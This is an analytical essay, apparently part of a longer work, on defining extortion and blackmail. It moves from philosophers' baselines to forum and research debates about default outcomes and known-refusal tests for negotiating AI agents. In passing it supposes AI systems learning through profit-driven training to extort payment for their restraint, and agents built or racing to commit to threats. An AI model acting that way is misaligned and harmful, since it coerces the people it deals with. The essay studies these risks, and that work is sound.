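The paradox of blackmail is that two lawful acts combine to make a crime. A woman who finds out that her neighbour is having an affair may lawfully tell his wife, and she may lawfully ask him for $1,000. But if she asks for $1,000 in return for keeping quiet, she commits blackmail, which is a crime in many countries.

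This is a difficult case for a moral baseline. If the woman has no duty to keep the secret, exposing the neighbour leaves him no worse off than her duties allow, so she is only offering to sell him her silence. A moralist could say that she has a moral duty of discretion that the law does not enforce, but this answer doesn't work for Stevens's blackmailer, who threatens to report a crime. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman holds that threatening an act is wrong if and only if carrying it out would be wrong. The encyclopedia mentions blackmail as a possible exception, because the threat may be wrong even when the act is permissible. Nuclear deterrence may be the opposite exception, in which the threat is permissible although carrying it out would be wrong.

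The legal philosopher Grant Lamond offers one leading solution, based on why the threatener chose the threatened act. On his account, the distinctive wrong of a coercive threat is that the threatener proposes to do something *because* the target does not want it done. A friend might tell the wife about the affair because she deserves to know, and he would have that reason even if the husband didn't mind. The blackmailer chose exposure because the husband dreads it, and it would be useless to her if he didn't care. Asking for money and revealing a secret can each be innocent, but by making one depend on the other, the blackmailer uses the husband's fear to get money.

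Lamond's account is close to the working definition of extortion, and it distinguishes in the same way between the blackmailer and the owner of stolen goods who threatens to sue. But it covers some threats that seem harmless. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who arranges for a social rival to sit between two bores at dinner. This may be unkind, but it hardly needs a moral justification, and the same seems true of threatening to do it. A strike threat is a more serious example, since workers threaten to stop work largely because their employer does not want them to. Lamond can answer that such threats need a justification and often have one. But then we need to know why the strikers' justification is good enough and the blackmailer's is not, which brings back the moral questions his account seemed to avoid.

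There is no agreed solution. Anderson notes that scholars disagree about what is wrong with blackmail and even about whether it should be a crime, partly because revealing the secret may benefit society.

### Power instead of a baseline

Anderson thinks philosophers need a baseline only because they look at coercion from the victim's side. They describe a threat by how it changes what the victim stands to gain or lose, and that change has to be measured against something. He proposes looking at the coercer instead. A robber and a bookseller can both impose a consequence on someone who refuses to pay, but the robber can shoot his victim and so prevent her from doing almost anything else. A bookseller who keeps his book has no such power over a customer.

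On Anderson's account, a coercer creates a large difference in power between himself and another person, or uses an existing one that is not that person's fault. He then uses this power to constrain what she can do, either directly, by shackling or imprisoning her, or by threatening to use it unless she obeys. Killing, serious injury and confinement are the clearest examples, because they prevent nearly all activity. Anderson extends the account to control over necessities, such as a monopoly of food, water or housing. His idea of coercion is broader than Schelling's, which excludes brute force.

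Anderson's account does not require the victim to give in, or even to change her plans. A law against murder is coercive even if it only threatens people who would never commit murder. Nor does the account require the coercer to act wrongly, so Anderson can say that a policeman justifiably coerces a robber. Bluffs are harder to explain, because a man with a toy gun lacks the power he claims to have. Anderson replies that the bluffer relies on the power of people with real guns who have carried out their threats. If bluffing became too common, such threats would stop working.

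Looking at power also reveals facts that comparing the victim's options can miss. In one of Anderson's examples, Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones gives him $50. Besides paying or letting Smith smash the car, Jones might lock it in a garage, disarm Smith, threaten him with something worse, or rely on the police. If Jones could easily protect himself but pays anyway, Anderson thinks we might reasonably deny that Smith coerced him.

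Anderson's closest example to the drowning swimmer is a man trapped in a deep hole with only one possible rescuer. The rescuer has great power over him, but Anderson says we also need to know how he got there. If he fell in through foolishness or bad luck, a rescuer who demands money may exploit him, but this is not normally the kind of case Anderson's account is about. If the rescuer dug the hole and pushed him in, it is coercion. The following table applies this reasoning to the lake, assuming that passers-by do not usually help:

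| Who demands $1,000 | Moral baseline | Zimmerman | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by who owes no rescue | Offer | Offer, not coercive | Not coercion |
| A passer-by who owes a free rescue | Threat | Offer, not coercive | Not coercion |
| The man who pushed the swimmer in to get money | Threat | Coercive offer | Coercion |

Anderson gets these results without comparing the swimmer's welfare to a baseline, but his account has some difficulty with a swimmer caught by a freak wave. This swimmer is not at fault, and the passer-by is using an existing difference in power, so Anderson's definition, taken literally, would count the passer-by's demand as coercion. His discussion of the hole suggests that it is not. To settle the case, he has to explain why bad luck should count in the same way as the victim's own fault. Judging fault may also require a moral judgement. Anderson allows for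 some moral judgements, and claims only that we can recognise the central cases without them.

Anderson's treatment of blackmail also depends on fault. If someone threatens to reveal a man's homosexuality or ancestry in a society where this would endanger him, Anderson can count the threat as coercive because it uses the power that society already has over him. Anderson is less concerned about a victim who is hiding his own bad behaviour, since that victim gave the blackmailer her power.

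The account is least useful for extortion when the threat is against something the target cares about. Anderson discusses the owners of a rabbit called Toby, who announced online that they would kill and cook him unless people who objected paid them $50,000. He denies that they coerced anyone who paid, because they had no power over the donors, who had no obligation to save the rabbit. He worries that otherwise anyone who felt compelled to prevent something they disapproved of could claim to have been coerced. This may be a good reason to keep such cases out of a theory of state power, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to pay. If the owners would never have thought of cooking Toby without the prospect of the money, their demand is extortion on the working definition, and paying it would encourage others to make similar threats.

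## Extortion defined by a default outcome

Anyone who builds an AI agent to hold money or negotiate has to decide in advance whether it will pay if threatened, the same choice the donors in the rabbit case faced. AI researchers who took up this problem mostly went back to a baseline, which they call the default point. It is the outcome if the proposer makes no threat.

### A borrowed vocabulary

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists "extortion (and other compellent threats)" among the ways cooperation between powerful AI systems could fail. "Compellent" is Schelling's word, although Clifton cites Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* rather than the later book that explains the term. For coercive threats, Clifton refers readers to Ellsberg's lecture on blackmail and to a 2007 paper on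 commitment and extortion by Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer. The agenda defines neither extortion nor compellence. Taken literally, Clifton's phrase makes all extortion compellent, which excludes deterrent threats such as threatening a witness to keep him silent.

Clifton can do without a definition because the agenda's main example already includes a default outcome. If the target gives in to a threat, he loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If he refuses and the threatener punishes him, he loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If nobody makes a threat, both get 0. Giving in counts as a loss because it is worse for the target than that 0. Had Clifton put the target at −12 when nobody approaches him, the same options of −5 and −10 would both leave him better off than if the "threatener" had never approached him.

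### Nesov's definition and his objection to it

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on decision theory, tried to define extortion in 2010. Like many writers on the subject, he used "blackmail" for extortion in general. On his definition, you are being blackmailed when another agent's decision leaves you with two options, both worse for you than the default, and one of them suits the blackmailer better. The default is what happens if he decides not to blackmail you. If the default is worse for you than either option, the exchange is ordinary bargaining.

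Alice's demand fits the definition. Bob keeps $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, both are less than the $10,000 he would have had, and Alice would rather he paid.

Nesov then objected to his own definition. By the time Bob hears the demand, the outcome in which Alice says nothing is no longer available. He must choose between $9,000 and nothing, just like a man who must pay $1,000 to save his $10,000 from an accident. Nesov asked why an outcome that neither man can reach should affect what they do. Yet without that outcome, he saw no way to tell the cases apart, because refraining from harm would look the same as doing good, and not blowing up your car would count as doing you a favor.

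He suspected that the word "blackmail" might describe how it feels when your mind has concluded, by a process you cannot inspect, that you shouldn't cooperate, rather than a feature of the situation. If so, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" leaves out the hard part, which is recognising blackmail. A person can rely on the feeling, but somebody programming an agent has to specify what triggers it.

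The default could be whatever takes the other party the least effort. A stranger who does nothing leaves your car intact and gives you no food, so charging you to spare the car is blackmail and charging you for food is trade. This works for Alice, who has to spend $500 to press the button. It doesn't work for someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave yours alone. Holding back is a sacrifice for him, but most people would still call the demand blackmail.

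When Alice was deciding whether to threaten Bob, the default outcome was still available to her, and her decision may have depended on how she expected him to respond. How Bob responds to threats can therefore matter, even though it cannot undo a threat she has already made.

### Looking for a definition without a default

Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, hoped to separate threats from offers without mentioning a default. He wanted decision rules for agents that resist blackmail but can still negotiate. He considered someone who commits himself to acting against his own interest unless the target does as he asks. In one example, he will publish letters from a love affair unless his former lover pays, although publication would hurt them both. In the other, he owns an object that he values at £9 and commits himself to rejecting any offer of £10 or less. If the buyer offers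 £9.50, he will turn down a profit of 50p. The two commitments have the same structure, but only the one about the letters looks like blackmail.

Richard Kennaway replied that there is an obvious difference. The woman in the letters example is worse off than if her former lover had never approached her, whether she pays or refuses, while a buyer who turns down the object is exactly where he was before. Armstrong answered that the buyer is worse off than if the owner had made no commitment. Both are right, because Kennaway's baseline is no negotiation, and Armstrong's is a negotiation in which the owner has made no commitment.

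Kennaway insisted that his starting point, the state of things before the negotiation, was an objective fact. Nesov answered with the case of an uninsured house in the path of a landslide. Before any talks begin, the house is standing, but its owner is about to lose it. If we allow for the landslide in describing the state of things, Nesov asked, why not also allow for a person whose way of making decisions will lead him to destroy the house? Armstrong concluded that he was having great trouble defining blackmail without a status quo.

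### Armstrong's game tree

In 2016 Armstrong defined extortion explicitly in terms of a default outcome. His game has the same moves as Alice and Bob's, and the victim either surrenders to the threat or resists it.

The table shows whether Alice and Bob's payoffs meet Armstrong's conditions, first in the original case and then in one where a wiring fault will set off the button at noon unless Alice stops it. If the button goes off, Alice will lose $500 and Bob will lose everything. Alice can stop it at no cost to herself, and offers to do so for $1,000.

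| Armstrong's condition | Alice threatens to press the button | The button will go off anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is the extorter's best outcome | Yes: $11,000, against $10,000 or $9,500 | Yes: $11,000, against $10,000 or $9,500 |
| Surrender leaves the victim worse off than the default | Yes: $9,000, against $10,000 | No: $9,000, against nothing |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than holding back | Yes: $9,500, against $10,000 | Yes: $9,500, against $10,000 |
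| Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than the default | Yes: $9,500, against $10,000 | No: $9,500 either way |
| Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default | Yes: nothing, against $10,000 | No: nothing either way |

Without the condition in the top row, the extorter would have no reason to make the demand. Armstrong uses the next three conditions to identify true threats and the last to identify extortion. By these conditions, Alice is extorting Bob in the first case and selling him a service in the second.

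In *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, which Armstrong started to collect test cases, one contributor imagined a baron whom a newspaper has offered $100,000 for a countess's compromising letters. He offers to sell them to her for $50,000. Most people would call this blackmail, but it isn't extortion on Armstrong's conditions, because the baron would profit from publishing. The contributor still saw a use for the narrower definition, because a countess known never to pay could discourage a baron who would lose money by publishing, but not one who could sell the letters to a newspaper.

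The requirement that surrender be worse than the default excludes throffers, and Nesov's definition has the same gap. Suppose Bob's bicycle is worth $200 to him and $1,000 to Alice, and would ordinarily sell for $600. Alice could offer $201, threaten to press the button if he refused, and take almost all the gains from the sale without meeting either definition.

Armstrong also notes that his definition has nothing to do with fairness. Depending on the default, many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, even though the protesters were demanding fair treatment.

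### When the default is a better deal

Armstrong describes trade negotiations as a series of threats, since each side implies it will walk away if it doesn't get acceptable terms. He doesn't regard this as extortion, because walking away normally leaves the other side no worse off than the default, though this is true only if the default is no deal.

Suppose the first edition of *On Liberty* is worth $1,500 to Bob and $600 to its owner, and that they would ordinarily settle on $800. The owner commits to refusing anything below $1,000. If the default is no sale, Bob gains $500 by paying and loses nothing by refusing, so this is trade. If the default is a sale at $800, Bob is $200 worse off if he pays and $700 worse off if he refuses. The owner does best if the book sells for $1,000, and if he carries out his threat he gives up the $200 profit from a sale at the usual price. With this second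 default, the proposal meets all of Armstrong's conditions for extortion. This is Frankfurt's objection about the merchant again, and Armstrong's tree gives no way to choose between the two defaults.

Armstrong returned to the problem in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, where he contrasts an extorter, who threatens to hurt people, with a negotiator, who threatens to wreck a deal. An extorter with twenty targets may benefit from punishing one who resists, because it frightens the other nineteen. A negotiator with twenty possible partners gets no such benefit from wrecking a deal, because the other nineteen will avoid him or offer him worse terms. The default therefore makes a practical difference that Nesov's objection does not account for. A negotiator's possible partners can go back to their default of having nothing to do with him, but an extorter's targets cannot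 get away from him so easily.

A reader tested this with Walmart, which has a reputation for demanding very low prices. A small supplier may have to sell to Walmart or close, so a refusal to buy could ruin it. The reader argued that refusing isn't extortion, because Walmart loses nothing as long as another adequate supplier will meet its terms. In one reply, checking a new supplier costs Walmart $1, no supplier will go below $10, and the present one asks for $10.50, so a replacement will cost at least $11. Walmart then loses at least 50 cents by refusing, and publicises the refusal to gain a reputation for toughness, which the reply counts as extortion. Even if we accept these figures, we still need to know how well off the supplier would be by default. If it grew by selling to Walmart, losing the orders leaves it much worse off than it expected to be, but perhaps no worse off than if Walmart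 had never bought from it.

### Four disputed defaults

Armstrong thinks extortion is hard to identify in real life largely because people disagree about the default, and he gives several examples.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. The Americans saw the default as a Cuba without such missiles, from which the Soviets had recklessly departed. The Soviets saw the default as countries being free to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Under the American default, complying would only put the Soviets back where they should have been. Under the Soviet default, removing the missiles would leave them worse off and an American attack would leave them worse off still, so the demand was extortion, assuming that an attack would also have hurt the United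 States. Armstrong adds that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seems to have been nuclear war. Almost any settlement would have been better for both sides than nuclear war, so practically nothing could count as extortion.

Armstrong's second example is a pay dispute in which workers earn $50,000 and management wants to pay them $45,000. The union says the default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. Management says the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means declining pay. If management threatens a lockout, the union can call it extortion, because the workers would be worse off than at $50,000 whether they gave in or not. If the union threatens a strike to keep the old wage, management can also call it extortion, because the company would be worse off than if it paid $45,000, whether it gave in or not.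 Armstrong then asks whether, if the two sides begin to reach an understanding, that becomes the default for the rest of the talks. If it does, a union that provisionally accepts $47,500 cannot go back to demanding $50,000 without appearing to make a threat. Each side would then have a reason not to suggest a compromise first.

Negotiators also try to change the default outcome. One says that he is satisfied with the terms but may be unable to control his army when it arrives. Another says that his president is crazy and needs some concession. Like Alice with her faulty wiring, each claims to be asking for help to prevent something that will otherwise happen, not making a threat. The other side may have no way to check whether this is true.

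In the third example, two people will die unless they trade water for food. Suppose one has ten units of water, the other has ten of food, and each needs at least three units of both. The owner of the water demands seven units of food for three of water. If the default is that both die, this is a trade that saves the food owner's life. If the default is an exchange of three units for three, the demand is extortion, because it leaves the food owner with three units of food instead of seven, and he dies if he refuses. Armstrong doubts that death can be the default when neither person would ever choose it, but the three-for-three exchange is also a questionable default, because it is not what happens if they fail to agree.

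The last example is a photographer who photographs an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures for a large sum. This looks like a clear case of blackmail. But perhaps he was photographing somebody else and the couple happened to be in the shot. He could then say he is charging them to suppress a photograph he would otherwise have used. Or perhaps he spends his time where such couples meet because he wants the extra money. In Armstrong's final version, no photographer goes there for the extra money, but those who work elsewhere cannot make a living and change jobs, so only the ones who photograph adulterers remain.

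That version is hard to reconcile with definitions that depend on intention, such as Zimmerman's, because the market produced the result without anyone planning it. Similarly, if training rewards whatever brings in money, an AI system might learn to put itself in positions where people pay for its restraint, even if neither the system nor its developers planned to extort anyone.

### Defaults fixed by norms

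According to Armstrong, explicit and implicit norms often create the default, which is why extortion is easiest to recognise when the extorter also breaks a rule or betrays someone's trust. A contributor to the thread of test cases gives the example of a couple who have not settled who will do the laundry and who will do the dishes, which are less work. If one says, "If you do the dishes I will do the laundry", nobody would call that blackmail. Now suppose the tasks and the proposed exchange are the same, but by custom she always does the laundry, and the only open question is who does the dishes. If she says she won't do the laundry unless he does the dishes, the contributor considers it blackmail.

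Another contributor said that this was closer to theft, since she benefits directly from skipping the laundry. That benefit would also exclude the example from Armstrong's definition, which requires the threatened action to leave the person who takes it worse off. But the example shows that a custom can set a default when the payoffs don't.

Norms can also fill gaps in a contract. In one of Armstrong's examples, a manufacturer agrees to make a car for £100. The contract doesn't specify a colour, because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the buyer, who much prefers black, assumes that nobody would use green. The manufacturer then commits himself to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. Ignoring his other costs, he would earn £99 with black paint at the original price or £109 if the buyer pays the extra £10, and he would lose £50 if he carries out the threat.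 Kennaway found this case easy to judge, because both sides could reasonably presume that the car would be black. Armstrong asked whether the answer would change if green paint cost less. At £2 it might, since the buyer would have less reason to assume the car would be black.

Armstrong accepted that much of the law, especially on ownership and contracts, could be seen as specifying defaults. He denied that the law's choices follow from any deeper definition, and cited the difficulties of intellectual property as evidence. Kennaway replied that any border looks blurred from close up, and that this needn't stop us from drawing it. That is a good defence of using norms in ordinary cases, though it assumes that someone has already drawn the border.

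In another of Armstrong's cases, a man has walled up compromising letters in a cave on his land, and the entrance is crumbling. He won't let anyone repair the cave unless the other person in the affair pays him. One contributor called this blackmail. But the same contributor thought that if the owner wanted to divert a river for his own reasons, knew this would expose the letters, and asked for money to leave the river alone, he would only be dividing the gains from an agreement. Another contributor was not surprised that such strange cases produce no clear intuitions, because people have no settled expectations about them.

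### Focal points and fair shares

Some who replied to Armstrong looked for a default in focal points, also called Schelling points, which are solutions that stand out enough for people to settle on them without discussion. Oscar Cunningham argued that threats and trades are both problems of dividing a gain. Selling the object worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer creates £991 to divide. In the case of the letters, suppose that keeping them private is worth £500 to the man and £2,000 to the woman, so that destroying them creates £2,500 compared with publication. The obvious division is for each to keep their own benefit, with no payment. If he demands £1,000, he is asking for £1,500 of the gain and leaving her £1,000. An agent that always insists on a fair share would therefore refuse him, without needing a separate rule about blackmail.

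This resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. As Clifton notes, people typically reject unfair divisions even though it costs them money. Another participant in the discussion suggested that calling something extortion is what it feels like to decide to reject such a division. Nesov, who had been dissatisfied with his own definition, found this explanation satisfactory.

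Cunningham's account does explain why a hard bargain and a threat can provoke similar anger, but it still relies on a default. He measures the gain relative to publication, as a blackmailer would like, and then treats the outcome in which the letters stay private and nobody pays as the fair division. That outcome stands out because people normally keep such letters to themselves. For the object worth £9, an equal split would give a price of £504.50, but the usual market price might stand out just as clearly.

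### Whether the right default matters

Armstrong suggests that picking a default is more important than picking the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. This seems right for the photographer. A rule that photographers may sell pictures of whatever they see in public would prevent many disputes, because couples could meet indoors. So would a rule that photographers must destroy such pictures, because they could work elsewhere.

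The suggestion is less convincing when a default rewards people for acquiring the means to do harm. Suppose everyone knows that buttons like Alice's go off at noon unless the target has paid. Bob can plan for this, but so can anyone thinking of buying a button. If a button costs $300 and brings in $1,000, people will keep buying them, and each purchase uses up $300 just to move money from one person to another. If the default is that people keep their money, nobody has a reason to buy one. One proposal in the discussion of Armstrong's tree was to avoid negotiation by choosing the default it would eventually produce. But people often don't know the result in advance, and participants in the discussion could not agree whether it had been clear before the Cuban crisis that the missiles would have to go.

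Armstrong's suggestion also requires someone to pick the default. The union and the company might both prefer a known default to endless argument, but each would prefer its own, so they may bargain over the default instead of the wage.

### Agents that share no norms

AI agents built by different developers may have no common customs to settle these questions. Suppose one agent is buying the book for Bob and another is selling it for the owner. Bob's agent treats an equal split of the gains as the default and refuses to pay more than $1,050. The seller's agent treats recent auction prices as the default and refuses to take less than $1,200. Each sees the other's terms as an attempt to extort a concession, so they make no deal and lose the $900 in gains a sale would have created.

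Developers may also be able to choose what an agent does by default. A human extorter has to pretend that they would do harm anyway, but a developer could build an agent that actually would. In the discussion of Nesov's definition, one participant pointed out that judging threats by what an agent would do anyway creates an incentive to become an agent that would do harm anyway. Its demands would then look like offers to stop.

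Another participant, Emile, saw no satisfying solution for cases without a focal point, except a race to commit first. Clifton describes the same danger for AI systems, which may want to commit to threats as early as possible to improve their bargaining position. If two systems do so at once, both may have to carry out their threats.

In his discussion of *extortion and brinksmanship*, Armstrong is more hopeful about large groups. He expects agents with different ideas of fairness to reach a rough consensus, because they lose deals if their standards are too strict and lose partners if they demand too much. Two powerful agents with nobody else to deal with would not be under this pressure. Armstrong's example is the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which he says had "no clear default state" and no best way to behave.

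Clifton sketches a way for such a pair to avoid disaster. Each agent commits to punishing the other only for rejecting a particular division of the prize, rather than for any refusal. If both use the same rule to work out the division, they agree and neither has to carry out a threat. As Clifton acknowledges, this can fail if they use different rules or estimate the payoffs even slightly differently. They could commit to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single proposal, but they would still have to agree on that procedure.

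## Extortion defined by what a known refusal would change

Some participants in online discussions of extortion hoped to define it without an agreed default, by looking at how the proposer's behaviour depends on the target's. One described a man who plays loud music and asks his neighbour for $10 to turn it down. The commenter would call this a trade if the man likes his music loud, and extortion if he plays it only so that people will pay him to stop. In both cases the neighbour can put up with the noise or pay $10 for quiet, so her options don't distinguish the trade from the extortion.

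The difference appears if we suppose that nobody could ever pay him. The music lover would go on playing, while the other man would have no reason to start. There are two ways to turn this idea into a definition:

- *The unresponsive-target test* asks whether the proposer would still do the harmful thing if the target could not respond to incentives.
- *The known-refusal test* asks whether the target would gain if the proposer knew in advance that he would refuse.

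Both replace a fixed default with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances.

### A target who cannot respond

In the discussion of Nesov's definition, a participant called MBlume suggested the unresponsive-target test, which takes as the default whatever the proposer would do if he didn't think the target responded to incentives. Pressing the button costs Alice $500 and would get her nothing from a Bob who never reacts to threats, so she wouldn't press it. Bob's default is therefore $10,000, and her demand is a threat. The owner of *On Liberty* would keep the book if nothing could induce Bob to pay, so Bob's default is to have no book, and the price is an offer.

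The test also handles some cases that defeat other baselines. If Alice starts her timer at nine o'clock and asks for money at ten, she is still making a threat, because she would not have started the timer if Bob could not respond. In the faulty wiring case, Alice asks for $1,000 to stop the button from going off, which counts as selling Bob a service under Armstrong's conditions. But if Bob could not respond, she would stop it anyway to save her own $500. Under the unresponsive-target test, her demand is therefore a threat, which seems right, since she is charging Bob for something she would otherwise have done for her own sake.

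MBlume's illustration came from Larks, another participant in the discussion under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, who had imagined asking for $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. MBlume thought Larks would save the child if there were no prospect of payment, so the demand is blackmail. Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips, would let the child drown in that case, so the same demand from Clippy is a trade.

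Under this definition, a decent person can be an extorter where an indifferent machine is not. This may seem odd, but it makes sense as advice to whoever has to pay. Larks will probably rescue the child even if he knows he won't be paid, but if Clippy is refused, the child dies.

Another participant, Will Sawin, objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" does not describe any particular agent. Such an agent still has to do something, and Nesov pointed out that it might routinely give away $1,000. An unresponsive Bob who sends Alice $1,000 every morning would have $9,000 whatever she did, so by this test a demand for $1,000 would leave him no worse off than his default. The test gives the expected answer only if we assume that an unresponsive Bob keeps his money. That assumption is a baseline for Bob's behaviour, even though the test was meant to rely only on facts about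 Alice.

### Threateners who enjoy the harm

MBlume noticed a further weakness in the unresponsive-target test. Suppose Alice would pay $600 for the pleasure of pressing the button. Pressing it costs her only $500, so she would do it even if Bob could not respond. Bob's default is then to lose everything, so the test classifies her demand for $1,000 as an offer to spare him. If agents pay whenever a demand is classified this way, people who deal with them have a reason to become sadists.

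MBlume's fix is to ask the same question about how the proposer came to enjoy the harm. If Alice acquired the taste because she expected people like Bob to pay, she would not have acquired it if targets were unresponsive, so her demand is still a threat. Unlike definitions that depend on intention, this fix also covers an AI system that acquired the taste through training for profit, without anyone planning it, because the training would not have produced that taste if people had been unresponsive and refused to pay.

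But the repair reintroduces a baseline, as a starting date. Bob has to compare his position with how things stood before Alice changed, and he may know nothing about her past. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he will meet someone who has always been a sadist and will press the button unless he pays. If he refuses all sadists, he loses $2,000 on average. If he pays them all, he loses an average of $200 to natural sadists, plus $1,000 to each person who becomes a sadist to profit from him. Refusing is the better policy if paying would attract two or more of these imitators, assuming that refusal would deter them all.

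A threatener can get a similar advantage without enjoying anything. A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers a driver who swerves to avoid a rolling boulder, because refusing to swerve wouldn't change its path. She also swerves for an animal too simple to predict what she will do. Agents therefore have an incentive to look like boulders, or to avoid predicting how others will react. In the discussion of Nesov's definition, benelliott had suggested that blackmailers could do the same by ignoring whether a target will pay when deciding whether to threaten him. If blackmailers were known to do this, a reputation for refusing would no longer protect anyone.

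However, threatening everybody is expensive if many targets refuse. Alice gains $1,000 from each target who pays and loses $500 on each who refuses, so she profits only if more than a third pay. If fewer than a third pay, she loses money, but so does each person who refuses.

### A target known to refuse

A commenter on Armstrong's game tree stated the known-refusal test: the target of extortion is better off if people know he won't respond, while someone offered a trade is better off if people know he will. Kingreaper had made the point in the earlier discussion in terms of whom the proposer approaches, saying that a target wants a threatener to pick somebody else but wants a trader to pick him.

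A more explicit version appeared in the same thread as the loud-music example. The thread discussed a short story in which aliens torture simulated people to make humanity surrender. One participant defined extortion as any proposal where the proposer knows that the target would have done best if the proposer had treated the target's refusal as certain from the start.

The table applies the test to Bob, who starts with $10,000. It assumes that Alice can commit to pressing the button and that the book is worth $1,500 to him:

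| Proposal | Bob accepts, and people expect him to | Everyone knows in advance that Bob will refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands $1,000 | $9,000 | $10,000, because she makes no threat | Extortion |
| The owner asks $1,000 for the book | $10,500 | $10,000, because there is no sale | Trade |
| An Alice who has always enjoyed pressing the button demands $1,000 | $9,000 | Nothing, because she presses it anyway | Trade |

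Many people would call the last demand extortion, but Bob does better by paying. The commenter on Armstrong's tree accepted this kind of result. He wrote that if someone is going to hit him anyway, he would like the option of paying a little to be hit less hard.

One reply was that "counterfactual" means the same as "default". The commenter agreed that people could use "default" that way, but thought the word encouraged them to start from norms, which matter here only if they affect what the proposer would have done. He thought the important question was how things would change if the target behaved differently, or if others expected him to. This has an advantage over arguing about what is normal, since two people with different ideas of fairness could still agree on what Alice would have done. But they would have to rely on evidence that Alice can fake. The commenter noted that an extorter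 wants the target to believe that things would have gone badly anyway, just as a seller wants a buyer to believe that the goods are valuable.

The test also lacks a general theory. The same commenter thought nobody understood decision theory well enough to state it cleanly. The later discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* concerns logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses partly based on how others will have predicted its choice. One participant asked whether anyone could formalise a version that would let us derive the outcomes of such games mathematically, and another recalled hearing that this was an open problem.

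### Haggling

Suppose a seller will accept anything above $10 for a widget, a buyer will pay anything below $20, and neither has anyone else to deal with. A participant in a forum discussion realised that, under his own model of threats, every firm price between those limits was a threat, whichever side named it. Two agents committed to ignoring all threats would never agree on a price, and would lose the $10 of value a sale would have created.

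The known-refusal test gives the same result. Suppose the seller insists on $18. A buyer who accepts gains $2. If the seller had known that he would refuse anything above $12, she would have asked for $12 and he would have gained $8, so by this test she is extorting him. But if the buyer insists on $12, he is extorting the seller, because she would have done better if he had known that she would refuse anything below $18. Even a firm price of $15 counts as extortion, because each side would gain from a reputation for holding out for a better price.

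We could take "refuse" to mean refusing any deal with this person. A buyer known to refuse every price gains nothing, so he is better off as someone who buys, and the seller's $18 price counts as an offer. This definition handles haggling without relying on a fair price, but it fails for threats that come with a small reward. Suppose Alice offers Bob $201 for a bicycle worth $200 to him, and threatens to press the button if he keeps it. If he sells, he gains a dollar compared with never selling to her. To identify this as extortion, we have to use the $600 he could ordinarily have got as a baseline for judging the $201.

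The participant who raised the widget problem suggested that a better model might use Schelling points. An agent would then ignore only demands for a worse deal than the one that stands out. This uses the obvious price as the default. He also considered defining a category of threats that an agent benefits from committing to ignore. That avoids naming a price, but whether the agent benefits depends on what the other side has committed to. Another participant compared the two sides to Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, each trying to think one step further than the other. Someone replied that both sides eventually want to close the sale, which gives them a reason to stop this regress, although each will try to stop it at a price that suits them.

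*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a repair that makes refusal probabilistic. Two people have to split $10, and one proposes to keep $6. Instead of always refusing, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than $5, so asking for more than half brings no advantage. If the proposer asks for $7, the other accepts with a probability somewhat further below 5/7.

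In the widget case, a seller who asks for $17 would gain $7 from a sale. If the buyer accepts 70% of the time, the seller can expect $4.90, less than the $5 she would get for certain by asking for $15. Most sales still go ahead, which matters if she asked for $17 because she honestly misjudged what was fair. The repair removes the need to classify her price as a threat or an offer, but it depends on two baselines. An equal split is used to decide which prices the buyer should accept less often, and no sale is used to measure the gains being split.

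### Counter-threats

In one of several objections to the definition in the thread about the aliens, a kidnapper will kill his hostage unless he gets a million dollars and a safe escape. A negotiator tells him that if he kills the hostage, she will kill him. The kidnapper now wishes he had hired someone to kill the hostage if his demands were not met, whatever he said later. If the negotiator had known that he could not back down, her threat would have been useless, so by the known-refusal test she is extorting him. By the same test, he is extorting the people who would pay the ransom, since he would not have taken a hostage if he had known they would refuse.

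One participant was willing to call the negotiator's threat extortion in a good cause. The person who wrote the definition thought that people don't call it extortion because it is proportionate and meant only to disarm the kidnapper's threat. If she had threatened to kill the kidnapper's child or his whole village, he thought, people would call both the negotiator and the kidnapper extorters. He also imagined an exchange that begins with a demand for a dollar, backed by the threat of a punch on the nose. Each side answers with a worse threat until one threatens to destroy the universe and the other hands over the dollar.

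Proportionality explains why the negotiator seems different from someone who threatens a village. But to use it, we have to know who made the first threat and what the situation was before it. That is easy in a kidnapping, and much harder when two governments disagree about which of them began a dispute.

A second objection is that the definition counts ordinary self-defence as extortion. A woman carrying a purse would kick, scratch and call for help if anyone tried to take it. A thief would do better if he could convince her in advance that resistance would make no difference to him, so by the definition she is extorting everyone she passes into leaving her purse alone. The definition treats her like a child who throws a tantrum in a shop until his parent buys him a toy, since a parent known never to give in would have a quieter trip.

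The participant who made this comparison would call the child an extorter, because he uses trouble to get something he has no right to, but not the woman, because she uses it to keep something that is hers. This repair gives the natural answer in both cases by adding a moral baseline to a test that was supposed to need only facts about behaviour.

When people disagree about rights, both sides can feel extorted. Larks mentioned firefighters' strikes, in which the union and the city accuse each other of endangering the public. Another participant described two flatmates, one of whom has been doing all the housework and announces that she will stop unless they share it equally. Her flatmate would have done better if she had known from the start that he would never help, so the test makes her the extorter. The definition's author replied that she might then have moved out, evicted him, or simply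 preferred a dirty flat to an unfair one. If so, a known refusal would not have helped him, and her ultimatum is not extortion. This defence keeps the test free of norms, but we then can't classify her demand without knowing how much she would put up with.

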